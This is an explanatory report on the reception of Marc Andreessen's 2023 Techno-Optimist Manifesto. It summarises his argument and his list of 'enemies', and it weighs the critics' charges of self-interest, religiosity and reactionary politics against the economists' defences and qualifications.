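# How the press and AI-safety writers received Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto

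## What did the manifesto say, and whom did it call the enemy?

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is an essay of about 5,200 words that the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published on 16 October 2023 in his Substack newsletter and on his firm's website. He argues that technology and free markets are the source of nearly everything good in modern life, and he lists the ideas that he thinks stand in their way. Journalists, economists and people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) responded within weeks, and some of them misreported what he had written.

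When Andreessen published the manifesto, he had money in AI and access to people who might regulate it. He had helped create Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, and then co-founded Netscape, which AOL bought in 1999 for $4.3 billion, according to The Conversation. In 2009 he co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, whose investments have included Facebook, GitHub, Lyft and Twitter. Axios' *Civilization depends on AI* (2023), a newsletter from the day after publication, put his fortune at around $1.8 billion. It also said he had the ear of Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, at whose AI forum he was due to appear on 24 October.

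The manifesto reads more like a creed than a paper. Jones (2023), in Fortune's report the same afternoon, *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*, counted 15 parts and 113 uses of "We believe". Many paragraphs are a single sentence. There are no footnotes. Instead, the last part lists 56 "patron saints" whose work Andreessen recommends. The "we" are people he calls Techno-Optimists. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* identified "we" as a16z when quoting him, but a notice under the version he posted on the firm's site attributes the views in such posts to the individual, not the company. The notice is boilerplate and therefore weak evidence, but Andreessen nowhere claims to be writing for the firm.

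### The argument

Andreessen begins with "We are being lied to", and says the lies are that technology takes jobs, widens inequality, ruins the environment and threatens the future. He argues that societies "grow or die" and that "everything good is downstream of growth", which he says has only three sources: more people, more use of natural resources, and technology. Because rich countries are losing population and resource use has physical and political limits, he concludes that only technology can sustain growth. He suspects that technology also drives the other two sources, since it made large populations and large-scale resource use possible. He then claims that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology creates, and supports this with a list of precedents, including the Green Revolution for starvation, electric light for darkness and vaccines for pandemics.

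Andreessen thinks markets are the best way to organise a technological economy. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that knowledge of what people want and can make is scattered among buyers and sellers, and that prices bring it together in a way no central planner can. He uses two textbook ideas to answer the fear of mass unemployment. The first is comparative advantage, the idea that even someone who is best at everything will buy most things from others because their own time is worth more elsewhere. He thinks this guarantees high employment at any level of technology. The second is that wages follow marginal productivity (what one more hour of work adds to output), so better tools mean higher pay.

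Jones found the outlook close to libertarianism, a word Andreessen does not use, and the description mostly fits. Andreessen rejects a universal basic income, which he thinks would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". But he also writes that profits do not conflict with a welfare system for the vulnerable, since markets create the wealth that pays for it. He cites an estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create.

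Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a term he credits to the philosopher Nick Land. He argues that invention lowers prices, lower prices leave people with money to spend, and the new spending draws entrepreneurs into inventing something else. He thinks this loop never has to stop because human wants are infinite. He wants people to push it along, and calls this accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development".

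The machine has two main inputs, intelligence and energy. AI belongs under the first, and it takes up much less of the essay than the later debate might suggest. Andreessen calls it a "universal problem solver" that could find new cures and prevent car crashes, and he describes deaths that AI would have prevented if it had not been slowed down as "a form of murder". He expects the productivity and pay of people working with intelligent machines to rise without limit. He wants to raise everyone's energy consumption to the level of the rich world and then multiply that a thousandfold, using nuclear fission now and fusion later. He thinks that if both inputs become cheap enough, physical goods will cost no more than pencils do today, and the human population could pass 50 billion and spread to other planets.

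The parts that follow are more exhortation than argument. Andreessen denies being a utopian and sides with economist Thomas Sowell's "constrained vision", which means taking people as they are and testing ideas against experience. He praises ambition, aggression and courage, and adapts a passage from an Italian Futurist manifesto. He calls Techno-Optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", open to the left and the right.

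### The enemies

The thirteenth part, "The Enemy", opens with a qualification: "Our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas." Andreessen then alleges that a "mass demoralization campaign" has worked against technology and "against life" for six decades, under a dozen names. Some come from environmental and development policy, such as sustainability, de-growth and the United Nations' development goals. Others come from the debate over what companies owe society, including ESG, the practice of judging firms by environmental, social and governance standards. The rest concern avoiding harm: "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", risk management and the precautionary principle. Andreessen does not identify anyone who ran the campaign. About the ideas' history, he says only that they are "zombie ideas", many of them derived from Communism.

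In a series of sentences beginning "Our enemy is", Andreessen also names stagnation, central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies, speech control, and experts who never bear the consequences of their advice. He does not list regulation as such. Jones noticed that the word appears, in any form, only in "regulatory capture", the process by which companies bend rules in their own favour. Andreessen argues most fully against the precautionary principle, the rule that a technology which may do serious harm should be restrained even before anyone has proved the harm. He writes that it would have stopped virtually all progress since the taming of fire, that its inventors meant it to block civilian nuclear power, and that it still causes enormous suffering. The list closes with a long quotation from Friedrich Nietzsche about the "Last Man", a comfortable creature who no longer strives for anything.

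Andreessen's list of enemies contains ideas, not people or teams, but early reports blurred this distinction. Axios wrote that he named "people who work on" stakeholder capitalism (the view that companies should serve workers and the public as well as shareholders), and VentureBeat wrote that he had singled out trust-and-safety and tech-ethics teams. The manifesto's text partly supports these readings. Andreessen's attack on the "know-it-all credentialed expert worldview" comes close to describing a kind of person, and he says those "captured" by the bad ideas suffer from resentment, before inviting them to become allies.

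A second mistake matters more here. The list does not include AI safety, AI alignment, effective altruism or transhumanism, and none of the four appears anywhere else in the essay. Accounts that have Andreessen naming them as enemies are wrong. The terms are easy to run together, so they need some separating:

- AI safety is the research and policy field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, up to and including human extinction. Alignment is the part of it concerned with making such systems behave as people intend.
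- An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AI is one possible source, alongside engineered pandemics and nuclear war.
- Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing most good. It has funded much AI safety work.
- Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to extend human abilities. Andreessen's essay is a good deal closer to endorsing it than to opposing it.
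- Trust and safety, which is on the list, is the work inside internet companies of limiting abuse, fraud and harmful content. It is a different occupation from AI safety, despite the shared word.

"Existential risk" appears once in the essay, in that list, and Andreessen does not tie it to AI. Many readers in October 2023 would have made the link themselves. On 30 May that year, hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures, including several heads of AI companies, had signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

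### The patron saints

The closing list starts with three accounts on X (formerly Twitter), then continues alphabetically by first name. Most of the people on it are economists, scientists and writers on technology, but it also includes Andy Warhol and John Galt, a character in a novel by Ayn Rand.

Two of the three accounts belong to founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022 and advocates developing AI and other technology as fast as possible. Its name parodies effective altruism. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, counts effective altruism and AI safety among e/acc's chief adversaries. Andreessen never uses the term "e/acc" in the manifesto, but he had it in his Twitter name at the time, as 404 Media pointed out.

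Six of the saints came up again and again in the response:

- @BasedBeffJezos is the e/acc founder whom Forbes identified in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer.
- @bayeslord is a pseudonymous writer and, according to Upstream's *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023), another co-founder of the movement.
- Nick Land is the British philosopher behind contemporary accelerationism. He treats capitalism as a force that remakes society by itself, and he is also a leading writer of the anti-democratic "neo-reactionary" right.
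- Filippo Tommaso Marinetti was the Italian poet who wrote the Futurist manifesto of 1909 and, a decade later, co-wrote the Fascist one.
- William Nordhaus is an American economist, best known for his work on climate change, and the source of the 2% estimate.
- Brad DeLong is an American economic historian, from whom Andreessen borrows the phrase "slouching toward Utopia".

### The June essay

Four months earlier, on 6 June 2023, a16z had posted another long essay by Andreessen, "Why AI Will Save the World". *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) reports that he told a podcast that a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington and that he wrote the essay in response. In the essay, he rejects four fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, end employment or deepen inequality. He accepts a fifth, that AI will help bad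 people do bad things, and proposes to counter it with existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI. He says the greatest danger is that China will come to dominate the technology.

Andreessen is much blunter about extinction in his June essay than in the October manifesto. He argues that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that the belief that it might kill people has grown into a doomsday "cult". He divides the campaigners for regulation into sincere "Baptists" and self-interested "Bootleggers", after the two groups that gained from Prohibition, and counts professional AI safety experts among the Bootleggers because they are "paid to be doomers". Gordon (2023), in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, drew attention to his further charge that a small group of "partisan social engineers" wants to control what AI may say. Readers who knew the June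 essay may have assumed that the manifesto had the same targets.

### The response, by date

- **17 October 2023.** Critical articles appeared within a day. They included a second piece from the same outlet, Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), and one by Meyer (2023), *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.
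- **20 October.** Fortune (2023) carried a reply from Gary Marcus, a founder of two AI companies, who calls himself a techno-optimist too.
- **21 October.** Andreessen and his business partner discussed the essay on their own podcast, which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), in *Why It’s Time to Be A Techno-Optimist*, introduced by noting how widely people were talking about it.
- **December.** Forbes revealed who was behind @BasedBeffJezos, and e/acc itself became a subject for the national press. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned against its approach to AI.
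- **August 2025.** Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three rival views of AI risk and chose the manifesto as the representative text of accelerationism, partly because that camp has few formal organisations to speak for it.

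## Why did critics call it self-serving, religious and reactionary?

Several critics of the manifesto in October 2023 called themselves optimists about technology. They objected that Andreessen had a financial stake in his conclusions, that he asked readers to take them on faith, and that he had tied them to an old and illiberal kind of politics. Critics often didn't separate these charges. The financial charge is the easiest to support, but it says the least about whether his conclusions are right.

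### Self-serving

On 19 October The Washington Post published Adam Lashinsky's column "Marc Andreessen's new manifesto is a self-serving cry for help". Two days earlier Amanda Silberling, Dominic-Madori Davis and Kyle Wiggers had written "When was the last time Marc Andreessen talked to a poor person?" for TechCrunch. As the title suggests, they thought a billionaire was a bad judge of what helps people with no money. Ed Zitron was harsher in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, accusing Andreessen of dressing up "selfishness and greed in the trappings of intellectualism". In *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf asked how long everyone must wait for Andreessen's investment portfolio to fix the climate.

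The day after the manifesto appeared, the artist Ben Grosser posted *Andreessen’s Techno-Optimist Manifesto as Redaction Poetry*, a copy with most of the words removed. Little remains of the passages on growth and markets except "growth", "more", "profits" and "advantage". An early version also cut the legal notice at the foot of the page down to words like "fund", "investments" and "profitable". The piece is funny, but it is weak evidence that the manifesto is self-serving. Andreessen says openly that growth and markets are his subject, the notice is boilerplate, and the same method could reduce almost any text to a few chosen words.

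Still, the firm did have a financial stake. a16z has invested in OpenAI and heavily in other AI startups, according to *Oligarchs and the Trump Admin* (2026), a profile of Andreessen by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project. Rules that made AI slower or more expensive to release could have lowered the value of such holdings. The firm had also launched a $4.5 billion crypto fund in 2022. But in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Manifesto’ is a 5,000-word rant*, Roberts (2023) noticed that the essay never mentions crypto or blockchain, and wondered whether Andreessen was abandoning them. The omission would be strange if the essay were meant to promote the firm's investments.

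Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, recommended crypto as a way to break the power of big banks and tech companies on a podcast the two first posted on 21 October. He praised it as "a real form of stakeholder capitalism", although the manifesto lists stakeholder capitalism among its enemies. Andreessen's own interests also conflicted with one another. He sat on the board of Meta, one of the giants that the free competition he calls for would threaten.

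If the critics are right about Andreessen's motives, readers have reason to check his claims more carefully and look for what he left out. But those motives aren't evidence that nuclear power is dangerous or that markets keep people poor, because people can profit from saying something true. Andreessen is badly placed to make this defense, though, because his June essay mocked AI safety experts as "paid to be doomers", and the same reasoning would discredit him for having a venture fund.

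Andreessen's reply to the charge had the same weakness. According to StationLM's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2026), a transcript of the podcast, Horowitz opened with the TechCrunch headline. He said that Andreessen came from a tiny town in Wisconsin, had no money from home and went to bad public schools, while the journalists who wrote the article had gone to expensive private ones. Andreessen called the article a case of "luxury beliefs", the writer Rob Henderson's term for opinions that comfortable people can hold without harm to themselves but that greatly harm others. Near the end of the hour he complained that most of the attacks had been on him rather than his ideas, and said he wanted "a better class of critic". That complaint is fair for the headlines quoted above, but he and Horowitz had themselves spent several minutes discussing where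 the three journalists went to school.

Andreessen also argued that markets help the poorest most, because they create jobs and because falling prices work like a pay rise. His example was the internet. People in the 1990s feared a "digital divide", but he said more people now have smartphones and internet access than have electricity or running water at home. He was wrong about electricity, since around nine in ten people in the world had it in 2023 and only around two in three used the internet. But phones have become cheaper, and that is a better reply to TechCrunch than his childhood is.

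### Religious

The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, called the manifesto "an apostolic credo for the Religion of Progress". A month later, in The Economist, he called it a "Nicene creed for the cult of progress", a reference to the statement of belief that many Christians recite in church. The historian Adam Tooze also heard a creed in the "We believe" refrain. On Foreign Policy's podcast of 17 November, he described the essay as a very American "faith-based view of history", close to the old habit of telling the past as steady progress towards the present.

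Farrell also compares Andreessen to the followers of Henri de Saint-Simon, a French utopian of the early nineteenth century who wanted a scientific elite to remake society on rational lines. Hayek ridiculed them as the "religion of the engineers", so Farrell finds it odd to see Hayek among Andreessen's patron saints. He sets a Saint-Simonian passage about humanity's destiny to exploit nature beside Andreessen's "We are the apex predator; the lightning works for us." The Saint-Simonians glorified the state while Andreessen glorifies markets, but Farrell thinks the similarity matters at least as much as this difference. In his view, both involve a small, self-appointed elite that uses the promise of a splendid future to dismiss present disagreements and treats anyone who objects as an enemy of progress.

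Farrell thinks the manifesto dismisses the question of who benefits. He relies on *Power and Progress*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that employers have repeatedly used new technology to monitor workers and extract more from them, and that the gains spread only where workers could organise and resist. On this account, AI could replace and monitor people or help them, depending on politics. Farrell calls the manifesto "a prosperity gospel for venture capitalists", after the preaching that promises believers wealth, because it assures investors that whatever earns a profit also does good.

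One reader who commented under Farrell's post cited press reports that Andreessen had fought a plan to allow just over 100 multifamily homes in Atherton, the very expensive California town where he lives. That would conflict with his wish for 50 billion people and for everything to be cheap. Another commenter agreed with Farrell but thought Andreessen was reacting to a real habit among journalists of assuming the worst about each new technology.

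Counting how often the manifesto says "We believe" proves little about its substance, since a person can state a well-supported belief 113 times. As Horowitz said on the podcast, nobody writes "on the one hand, on the other hand" in a manifesto. A better test is whether any evidence could make Andreessen drop a claim.

Some of Andreessen's claims can be tested against evidence. On a podcast, he defended markets by pointing to the planned economies of the twentieth century and to China, where he said living standards rose as the Communist Party loosened its control of trade. To defend his view of natural resources, he cited a bet that could have gone either way. The economist Julian Simon wagered that a basket of commodities would get cheaper over ten years, the biologist Paul Ehrlich wagered that it would not, and Simon won.

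Other claims in the manifesto cannot be proved wrong. If more technology can solve any material problem, then any unsolved problem can be blamed on too little technology. If the techno-capital machine spirals upward forever, no slump counts as evidence against it. On this point Farrell and Tooze seem to me right in substance, whatever one thinks of the refrain. There is also a gap between Andreessen's good evidence and his conclusions. The failure of Soviet planning is a strong argument against Soviet planning, but it is little evidence about whether a market economy does worse when it tests its AI systems.

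Andreessen denies worshipping anything. He said on the podcast that people have used virtually every technology, starting with fire, for both good and ill. He added that expecting technology and markets to settle the meaning of life would put "too much of a burden" on them, and told listeners to look for it inside the human soul. James Pethokoukis, in *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics* (Faster, Please!), called the charge of blind faith cartoonish and quoted the manifesto's modest aim of "doing the best fallen humanity can do". Levin (2024), a sympathetic critic, thinks Andreessen misses the deeper roots of the problem but found the essay "(mostly) resistant to utopian temptations".

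These are decent answers to someone who thinks Andreessen expects heaven on earth, but they don't address Farrell's complaint about missing politics. Another passage of the podcast comes closer. Andreessen recalled President Truman throwing the physicist Robert Oppenheimer out of his office, and said that an elected president, not the inventor, should decide how to use a new weapon. He asked technologists to be humble about running society. That is hardly a call for rule by engineers, though he aimed it at AI researchers who warn about their own work and did not extend it to investors.

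By December Farrell had widened the charge in his Economist essay, *AI's Big Rift is Like a Religious Schism*. He recalled that Saint-Simon had wanted a 21-member "Council of Newton" to direct the progress of the sciences, and that the movement broke up into feuding sects. Farrell saw AI engineers dividing the same way, with one sect worshipping progress and another living in terror of a godlike machine. Andreessen had already called the second group a cult in June, so both camps had now been accused of being religious. The comparison has some merit as a description of how the two groups behave, but it isn't evidence about whether the machine is coming, because people can hold a true belief with religious fervour or profit from it.

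Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) still uses Andreessen's phrase for AI, "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone", as its example of how some writers treat AI as more like magic than technology.

### Reactionary

In his New York Times column of 26 October, Ezra Klein called Andreessen's outlook "reactionary futurism". The label seems at odds with itself, because a reactionary wants to undo social change and return to an earlier order, while Andreessen hopes for fusion power and settlements on other planets. In the passage that New Savanna's *Ezra Klein on Andreesen's Reactionary Futurism* (2023) reproduces, Klein finds Andreessen's views on technology crude and says his outlook is distinctive because it pairs a reactionary's gloom about modern society with a futurist's rosy view of the future. Klein placed Andreessen in a coalition of people who believe that society used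 to be hard and has gone soft.

The alleged demoralisation campaign, the Last Man and the praise of aggression all bear him out. Andreessen also rewrites a maxim from Marinetti's Futurist manifesto. Artefacts of Writing's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto revisited* (2025) gives the original in English, and only one word of the opening differs:

- Marinetti: "Poetry must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown"
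- Andreessen: "Technology must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown"

Both men then want those forces to bow before man. Andreessen tells readers that he is paraphrasing a manifesto from another time and place, but he names Marinetti only in his list of patron saints. He also leaves out the maxims in which Marinetti glorifies war and scorns women. The borrowed lines contain no political programme, and Marinetti wrote them before the Fascist manifesto. The paraphrase therefore doesn't make Andreessen a fascist, though it does suggest that he either didn't mind the association or enjoyed it.

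Jacobin's *Marc Andreessen’s “Techno-Optimist Manifesto” Is Just Old-School Reactionary Elitism* (2024) found only old right-wing elitism in the manifesto, drawn from Nietzsche and Hayek, and none of the futurism Klein saw. Farrell makes a more careful version of this argument. He credits the political theorist Corey Robin with observing that Hayek, although he stressed that knowledge is scattered, gave rich elites a special role in guiding progress, a view that suits founders who want to reshape the world.

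Elizabeth Spiers, also in The New York Times, called the manifesto "rambling and often contradictory" and less coherent than that of the Unabomber, who killed people in a campaign against industrial technology. That was more insult than argument, but she made a fuller case in *The Anti-Intellectualism of Silicon Valley Elites*, a 2026 column for The Nation. She ties Andreessen to Curtis Yarvin, a neo-reactionary blogger who wants a chief executive to run the government, and accuses Andreessen and his peers of despising any learning they cannot sell. The link to Yarvin is evidence about Andreessen's associations. The manifesto's list of patron saints doesn't include Yarvin, though it does include Nick Land, a thinker of the same school.

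Other evidence counts against the label. Andreessen allows for a welfare system and invites the left to join him. On the podcast, when a listener asked about opposing the state, Horowitz answered that a free society needs one and that he was really against communism. Andreessen added that this meant being against authoritarians as well. Klein's compound phrase is still accurate, because it means only that the essay puts a story of decline next to a vision of progress, which it does. Jacobin's version is a stronger claim than the essay supports.

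Meyer made a narrower objection. He wrote that he was "all for techno-optimism" but did not believe that the manifesto was "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". He argued that the course of a society's progress is political, and that an essay defending libertarian capitalism and ending with a list of enemies is a political tract. He thought Andreessen spent much of it fighting straw men, and asked who was calling for AI to slow down in medicine. He conceded that some people do take an absolute line, such as Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who saw no good use for generative AI in the hands of big technology companies. His main complaint was that Andreessen left no room for positions between the two extremes. Meyer sees risk management and tech ethics as ways of choosing a route to abundance. I can't find a good answer to him in the podcast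 or anywhere else.

Axios thought Andreessen had a strong case that slowing technology is riskier than letting it run, but that his list of enemies spoiled it. The list made him seem to dismiss risk management just as witnesses at the fraud trial of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, were describing what happens without it. Axios also pointed out that a16z has a written code of ethics and that Meta employs a large trust-and-safety workforce. It offered a charitable reading, that Andreessen put the terms on the list in quotation marks because he thinks they are sound ideas that people have taken too far. Horowitz said something similar on the podcast. He said critics had heard a call for technology to run wild, when the point was to keep building new things and fix the faults as they appear. That position is much milder than the manifesto's text, which describes a "demoralization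 campaign" waging war "against life".

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, directed his criticism at American culture instead. His City Journal article, *Trolling the Intelligentsia with Optimism* (2023), opens by saying that the very existence of such a manifesto reveals something worrying about that culture. On this view, people should be troubled that technology needs defending at all. That may be right, but if Andreessen was trolling, he can hardly complain that critics answered the provocation instead of the economics. Some did answer the ideas. Meyer and Axios had both published before he recorded his complaint, and he granted on the podcast that there had been "a few" serious responses. He singled out one from someone on Twitter, who said that many inventors work out of love for other people, a motive the manifesto treats as too weak to organise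 a society.

### From manifesto to endorsement

In July 2024 a16z published its Little Tech Agenda, a plea to spare startups from rules and taxes that big companies can absorb more easily. Andreessen and Horowitz said they would back any candidate who supported it, and they endorsed Donald Trump on their podcast the same month. Andreessen had donated to Democrats for years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Marc Andreessen Bet Big on Trump to Ward Off Tech’s Detractors* (2025).

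Andreessen's endorsement of Trump confirms Meyer's point that the philosophy had a candidate, at least for Andreessen himself. It is weaker evidence for calling the manifesto "reactionary", because the two men gave mostly policy reasons, and a person could want those policy changes without longing for a harder age. The reasons also fit the manifesto. Trump's platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and the two men believed that Gary Gensler, then the chief US securities regulator, was running a campaign against crypto.

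Mike Masnick thinks policy was a pretext for the founders' endorsement of Trump. In Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (June 2026), he revisits their endorsement podcast and finds them most indignant about the meetings they didn't get. They had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, but never Biden, and Gensler had turned down at least half a dozen requests. But Trump had dinner with them for three hours at his golf club. Masnick also quotes the investor Jason Calacanis, who said Silicon Valley was angry at Biden because "Biden didn't return their calls."

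Masnick's best evidence came in June 2026, when the Trump administration forced Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for a time and had OpenAI limit the release of another. This was roughly what Andreessen and Horowitz had said they feared from Biden, and Masnick could find no public sign that they regretted endorsing Trump. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* also links the manifesto to the endorsement and then to the disappointment.

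Techdirt's evidence doesn't fully support its headline. Calacanis was describing other people's motives, and the founders' silence could have had many causes, including a wish to keep their influence with the president for later disputes. Seeking access is also hard to separate from seeking policy changes, since people who want a policy changed need access to those who make it. The silence does count against the idea that the founders were following a principle consistently. Someone who had called a slowdown in AI "a form of murder" might have been expected to object when a government he supported ordered one.

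The access itself is easier to establish. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that by February 2026, top White House officials and senior Republican aides were regularly calling a16z before any other outsider when they considered moves that could affect tech companies' AI plans. Revolving Door Project, citing Bloomberg, reports that the firm influenced the contents of Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. Sriram Krishnan, a general partner at a16z for four years, advised the White House on AI until June 2026. On the 2023 podcast, Andreessen had insisted that being pro-business is different from being pro-market. He complained that large companies' lobbyists write the rules that govern those companies, and that officials go easy on firms that may hire them later. He would presumably say that his firm uses its influence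 to open markets, not close them, but its relationship with the White House is close to the arrangement he had condemned.

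## What did economists and progress writers defend, and what did they dispute?

Economists and progress writers (who study and promote economic and technological progress) argued more about Andreessen's economics than about his motives. Almost all of them accepted that technology has made people much richer. They disagreed about whether it does so by itself or only when people choose good policies, so they also disagreed about how much of the manifesto to accept.

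### Full endorsement

James Pethokoukis, the policy writer who had said that the critics "fail basic economics", wrote in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that he had yet to find a word in the manifesto he disagreed with. He was hardly a neutral judge, since two weeks before the manifesto appeared he had published *The Conservative Futurist*, which makes much the same case, and Andreessen had written a blurb for it.

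Pethokoukis's best argument was a reply to Lucas Ropek of Gizmodo, who had quoted Andreessen's passage on productivity growth as an example of bad libertarian economics. In Faster, Please!, Pethokoukis answered that the passage was simply economics, and cited Paul Krugman, who is not a libertarian, on how much productivity matters in the long run. The argument relies on diminishing returns. An economy that keeps adding workers or machines of the same kind gets less from each addition, so it eventually needs better methods to keep growing. Pethokoukis draws an "Arrow of Prosperity" from technology to productivity to growth to higher incomes for everyone over the long run.

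Pethokoukis is right about the passage Ropek chose, and most of the causal chain is standard economics. The last step is doubtful because output per person is an average, which can rise while some people gain nothing. Pethokoukis also wants government to pay for basic research that businesses tend not to do. This departs from the manifesto less than it seems to, since Andreessen lists basic research among the things that market wealth should pay for.

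In the interview, Andreessen said that US productivity had grown roughly twice as fast before about 1968 as it has since, and that the slowdown was uneven. He argued that televisions became cheap because companies were free to innovate, while healthcare, education and housing stagnated and became expensive. He blamed a "bureaucratic class" hostile to change. Economists have another explanation for part of this pattern, called Baumol's cost disease. A teacher needs as long to teach a class as in 1970, but schools must raise pay to compete with employers whose workers now produce more, so costs would rise even if nobody obstructed anything. Housing fits Andreessen's account better, because local rules often stop people from building.

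Several technology executives also praised the manifesto, among them Tobias Lütke of Shopify, Brian Armstrong of the crypto exchange Coinbase, and Steven Sinofsky, an investor who used to run Microsoft's Windows division. Andreessen's firm, a16z, had invested early in Coinbase and made Sinofsky a board partner. The praise shows that the essay appealed to its natural audience but adds little to the economic argument.

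### Endorsement with conditions

The statistician Nate Silver went through the manifesto claim by claim for his book *On the Edge* (2024) and agreed with 84% of its statements, or about 91 of the some 108 he counted. He thought many of the others exaggerated, and he rejected accelerationism where AI might threaten human survival. The percentage is a poor measure of how strongly he endorsed the manifesto, because some statements are more contentious than others. A reader could agree with "We believe in the truth" or that rich is better than poor, and still reject the few statements that matter for policy.

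The economics blogger Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto in his weekly roundup, then wrote a long essay, *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, because the manifesto didn't quite express his own view. The essay separates two beliefs that people often conflate. "Positive" techno-optimism is the belief that plenty of useful technology remains to be discovered, and "normative" techno-optimism is the belief that new technology will make the world better. Smith expects huge advances in autonomous drones, for example, but he thinks armies will be their main users and isn't confident that they will improve human welfare.

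Either belief can be passive or active. A passive optimist expects the good outcome whatever people do, and an active optimist expects it only if they take the right steps. Smith combines the distinctions in a chart, which comes to this:

| | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | Discoveries will keep coming regardless | Discoveries will keep coming if people support research |
| **Normative** | New technology will improve life regardless | New technology will improve life if people choose good policies |

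Smith considers himself mainly an active optimist. He thinks there is much left to discover, but worries that Congress will not fund the science and that Chinese theft of intellectual property makes research less rewarding. He thinks technology usually improves life, but points out that factory work became tolerable only after years of labour regulation. He admits that his normative optimism rests on a moral intuition that people should have as much choice as possible, and on faith that societies eventually use their choices well. China's digital surveillance and the harm that human expansion has done to animals both test that faith.

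This leads him to take several names off Andreessen's list of enemies. He keeps de-growth, but says government, bureaucracy and even monopolies have all helped technology along:

- **Government.** Public money or public agencies helped produce nuclear power, the internet, the Human Genome Project and the Covid vaccines.
- **Bureaucracy.** A US environmental law known as NEPA lets private citizens hold up projects in court for years. Smith would replace that with competent officials who can check a project quickly and approve it.
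- **Monopolies.** Bell Labs, the research arm of the old US telephone monopoly, invented the transistor, and Google did much of the basic research behind generative AI.

Smith defends sustainability with a story about a small band that lives off a grove of fruit trees. They learn to cook and eat the seeds, which gives them more food for a while, but no new trees grow and eventually they starve. The de-growth answer is to stop cooking the seeds. Smith prefers that they learn to cultivate trees, eating some seeds and planting the rest. More technology solves the problem, as Andreessen would expect, but only if somebody notices in time that the grove is dying.

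The economist Joshua Gans, who was much less friendly to the manifesto, also argued that technology improves because people notice its faults and are dissatisfied with it. He used Andreessen's own career as an example. The internet existed for decades before the web browser, and people built browsers because the older tools were so clumsy. Gans argued that a society made up only of techno-optimists might have trouble improving anything. He agreed in broad terms that markets let individuals achieve good collective results, but he objected to calling critics liars when they may simply have different preferences, and he doubted Andreessen's claim that profits and social welfare have never been in conflict.

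Andreessen could reply that his list of precedents starts from problems such as hunger, darkness and cold. But he also treats much of today's criticism as an effort to demoralise inventors, and Gans answers this well by arguing that inventors learn from complaints what to fix. Gans's alternative manifesto is one sentence long: "I believe everyone needs to calm down." He overstates his case when he says Andreessen wants people to label themselves effective accelerationists, because Andreessen never asks for this in the manifesto.

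### Karpf's reply to Smith

Political scientist Dave Karpf rejected the choice between optimism and pessimism. In *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?*, he wrote that Andreessen was repeating what WIRED magazine preached in the 1990s, as if nobody had tried it since. According to Karpf, governments had cut taxes on the wealthy and stopped regulating technology monopolies, and the public had applauded. In return, he said, Americans got the widest wealth gap since the 1920s. He called Andreessen's optimism a "shield", a way of asking people to judge technology investors by their ambitions instead of their record. The wealth gap is evidence that the gains were very unequal, but it doesn't show that poorer people gained nothing.

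Karpf's more useful objection is that people can choose the direction of technology, which "isn't a dial" that they can only turn up or down. AI will develop differently if the largest profits are in weapons than if they are in laboratory science, and a government could spend heavily on chip production while requiring audits for bias and protecting patients' privacy. Karpf calls this approach technological pragmatism, which involves asking how a technology works, which existing practices and powers it will strengthen, and who can change its course. Karpf thinks trust-and-safety workers do this, and that Andreessen mistakes them for pessimists.

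He also cited one of the manifesto's "patron saints", Brad DeLong, against Andreessen, saying that Andreessen had plainly not read DeLong's *Slouching Towards Utopia*. Andreessen told Pethokoukis that he doesn't agree with DeLong on everything but likes the title phrase, which he takes to mean that flawed people can still make steady improvements. The book is less cheerful than Andreessen's reading of its title. DeLong describes an enormous rise in wealth after 1870 and a repeated failure to share and use it well, and he presents Hayek's case for markets alongside the economist Karl Polanyi's case that people will not accept every outcome markets produce.

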